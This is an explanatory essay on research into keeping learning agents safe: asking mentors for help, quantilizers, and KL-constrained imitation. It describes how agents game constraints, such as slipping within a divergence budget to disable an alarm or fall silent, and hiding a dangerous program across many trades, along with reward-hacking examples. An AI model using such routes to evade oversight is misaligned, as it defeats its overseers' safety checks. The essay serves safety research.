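*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through all $T$ steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help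 to approach zero as $T$ grows.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero faces near-certain catastrophe. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that asks a mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

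They get a positive result by adding two assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ for the mentor's action. Then for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If $L$ is 1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most one percentage point of risk. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. This rules out the patternless sections.

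The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It keeps mistakes rare by lowering the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and it usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights. It occasionally asks the mentor a question at random. To limit the harm from any mistake, it also always asks when the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

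If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{regret}\lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}},\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}.$$

With $n=1$ and a million steps, this comes to a regret of about 1 percent and a question at one step in ten. With $n=10$, the bound on questions falls to one step in ten only after $10^{42}$ steps, and real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe.

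A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, covers agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that goes through the fatal door falls short at every later step. The average shortfall per step still approaches zero, and so does the rate of asking. The paper may contain the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited world where mistakes can be permanent. For $n=10$, the new bound limits questions to one step in ten only after $10^{22}$ steps, which is better than the earlier bound but still impractical. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for use, and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could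 improve the bounds considerably.

The assumptions matter more than the rates. The guarantee assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are and can observe the whole state, so it doesn't cover the jammed gauge. The guarantee also measures the agent only against its mentor, so asking doesn't help if the mentor doesn't know which door is safe. A good mentor is easy to imagine for an AI doctor, but a superintelligence might need advice about technologies that no person understands.

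### Asking too late

In these proofs, the agent is given its measure of similarity. A trained agent has to rely on something it has learned, and Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that this can fail just when the agent most needs help. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right and a mentor agent with the coin in random places. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with a randomly placed coin and let it ask the mentor for its next move whenever it seemed unsure, for instance when even its most likely action had an unusually low probability.

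The agent always did better when it asked for help than when it never asked, but it asked most of its questions too late. It rarely asked when it came across the coin, and usually asked once it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. Asking at random, at the same rate, worked significantly better than using any of the five measures of uncertainty, probably because some of the random questions came before the mistake.

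Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual inputs. It did better than the measures of uncertainty, especially when it used the agent's internal activity instead of the image on the screen, but it was only about as good as asking at random. To find out why, they trained two rules for when to ask directly on the test levels, which real developers usually can't do. Under the rule based on the image, the agent asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Under the rule based only on the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges.

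The agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin at all, since the agent could do well in training without tracking it. The same gap in training that gave the agent the wrong goal also left it unable to notice that anything had changed. This is a serious problem for any detector that depends on the agent's internal representations, though a language model trained on a wide range of text probably represents much more than a CoinRun agent does.

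Real agents may also have to work with a helper they have never met. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) released a benchmark for this harder case. The agent has no contact with experts during training and has to decide in new environments when to hand over control. The benchmark uses simulated experts, so researchers can compare methods without paying people to stand by.

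Letting language model agents quit a task can make them safer with little loss of helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 12 models on tasks with simulated tools, adding one instruction to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by an average of 0.40, and by 0.64 for the proprietary models, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The instruction's benefit depends on the model recognizing when a task is beyond its ability, though, and a model that competently pursues the wrong goal may be confident.

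### Choosing from the better actions

A *quantilizer* stays close to known behavior without having to recognize unfamiliar conditions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed it as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action that scores best on its goal. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q$ at 1 percent, it picks from the best 1 percent of what that person would be likely to do, as judged by the goal.

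Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer drops the actions below the cutoff and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1 again. Since the rest had a total probability of $q$, each one's probability grows by a factor of $1/q$ (an action right at the cutoff may grow by less). The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is therefore never more than $\gamma(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and is never negative, then

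$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, an action chosen by a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the goal, and even if the goal ranks every catastrophic action at the top.

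The railway junction example from Cross and colleagues shows how much a quantilizer can help. A powerful optimizer with the wrong goal raised the chance of a crash from one in a million to 91 percent. A quantilizer with the same wrong goal and $q$ at 1 percent would cause a crash one time in 10,000 and otherwise let both trains go straight on. Its expected human value would be 0.8999, and the best possible is 0.9.

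The junction is an easy case because a third of the trusted actions were already the right one. The limit of $1/q$ on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person would find a plan to cure a disease once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent finds it at most once in ten million. To find it reliably, $q$ would have to be about one in a billion. The bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million harm would then be 1,000, which is no limit at all because probabilities never exceed 1. A quantilizer is therefore a good way to get somewhat better than human performance, but not the extraordinary results that people want from a superintelligence.

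The bound also weakens when the agent makes many choices. Three choices in a row, each from the top 1 percent, can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely than it was under the trusted distribution. This matters when harm depends on the combination of actions, but not when the harms of each choice just add up. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as code. No single trade would be unusual, but a million of them could spell out a dangerous program. Designers can avoid this by applying the limit once to the whole plan, but the agent then gains much less from each choice.

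MIRI also warns of trouble when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The trusted distribution may do well on average only because a few excellent actions make up for some terrible ones. If the goal ranks the terrible actions high and the excellent ones low, the quantilizer becomes more likely to take the terrible actions and less likely to take the excellent ones that made up for them. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if the goal can both overrate and underrate actions without limit, quantilizers have no guarantee, while plain imitation still has one. If the goal can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, quantilizers do have a guarantee, but imitation or optimization offers a better one.

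Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from the best of a set of human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at the strictest setting, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Having fewer examples to learn from seems to have hurt performance there more than the higher quality of those examples helped.

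### Imitating people in situations they never met

A quantilizer needs a distribution it can trust, and nobody has a complete record of what careful people would do in every situation. In practice, developers would use a model that has learned to imitate people. They already do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning and penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier, purely predictive version. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*,

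$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the imitator. An agent that always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability $p$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. The divergence is infinite if the imitator would never take the action.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent can stay close to an imitator of a person while doing something the person would never do. A person may have no inclination to disable an alarm in some new situation, but an imitator that has never seen the situation can't rule the action out, so it gives it a small probability. The agent can then disable the alarm while diverging only modestly from the imitator, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

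The main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an account of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the human data so far, there is another that behaves in exactly the same way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the agent's goal almost perfectly. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator has to give it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, because both fit all data from before the event equally well. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program, diverging from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits over its whole remaining life. $\Delta$ can be small if the goal and the event are simple, and it doesn't depend on how safe the people were.

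More human data helps very little. Simple events that have never happened before become harder to find, but they keep turning up, just as self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions missing from their enormous datasets. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the safe limit on divergence rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to a budget of 10 or 20 per conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies gave silence a middling 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silences,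 Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same thing less consistently. That budget corresponds to behavior that Mixtral would show once in 22,026 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,026 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral's own teaching above that of the agent with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of cases.

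The experiment shows that an agent can use a small allowance to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow, and then stay there. The agent's silence is far from a catastrophe, though, and real networks don't weigh up every possible program. An imitator's uncertainty also weakens the safety bound for quantilizers. If people would cause some harm one time in a million, but an unsure imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with $q$ at 1 percent the bound on the chance of that harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

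Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behavior that is still plausible. If three models put the chance of some action at 30, 20 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent with any finite budget can't take it. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. An earlier theorem implies that the probability of asking eventually falls to zero.

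This handles unfamiliar conditions better than a separate detector, because disagreement between the models serves as the warning. But nobody knows how to build it. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and the researchers hesitate to substitute a handful of neural networks where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might overlook the same thing. The researchers also expect the method to yield only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

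### When caution is costly

In some states, stopping is dangerous. A controller that freezes during a storm can let a power grid collapse, and an agent that quits halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. Designers can give the system several fallbacks, such as holding the last safe setting or finishing the current step first, but the system then has to choose between them in conditions it doesn't understand. If it reliably stops in such conditions, other people can also stop it by creating them. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

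Training can also undermine an agent's habit of waiting when conditions are doubtful. An agent that gets no reward while it waits has a reason to treat doubtful conditions as familiar, but rewarding it for waiting gives it a reason to give up on hard tasks. A fallback is safer when a separate program triggers it and the agent's reward doesn't depend on how often that happens.

Even rare questions slow a fast system down. Suppose an agent takes one second per step, and a person takes five minutes to answer a question. If the agent asks about one step in a hundred, it spends three quarters of its time waiting. A competitor's agent that never asks would work four times as fast, and in most weeks nothing would go wrong. Driverless car companies face the same pressure, but regulators can apply the limits to all of them. California requires every company seeking a driverless car permit to state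 the conditions in which its vehicles are designed to operate, and it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident.
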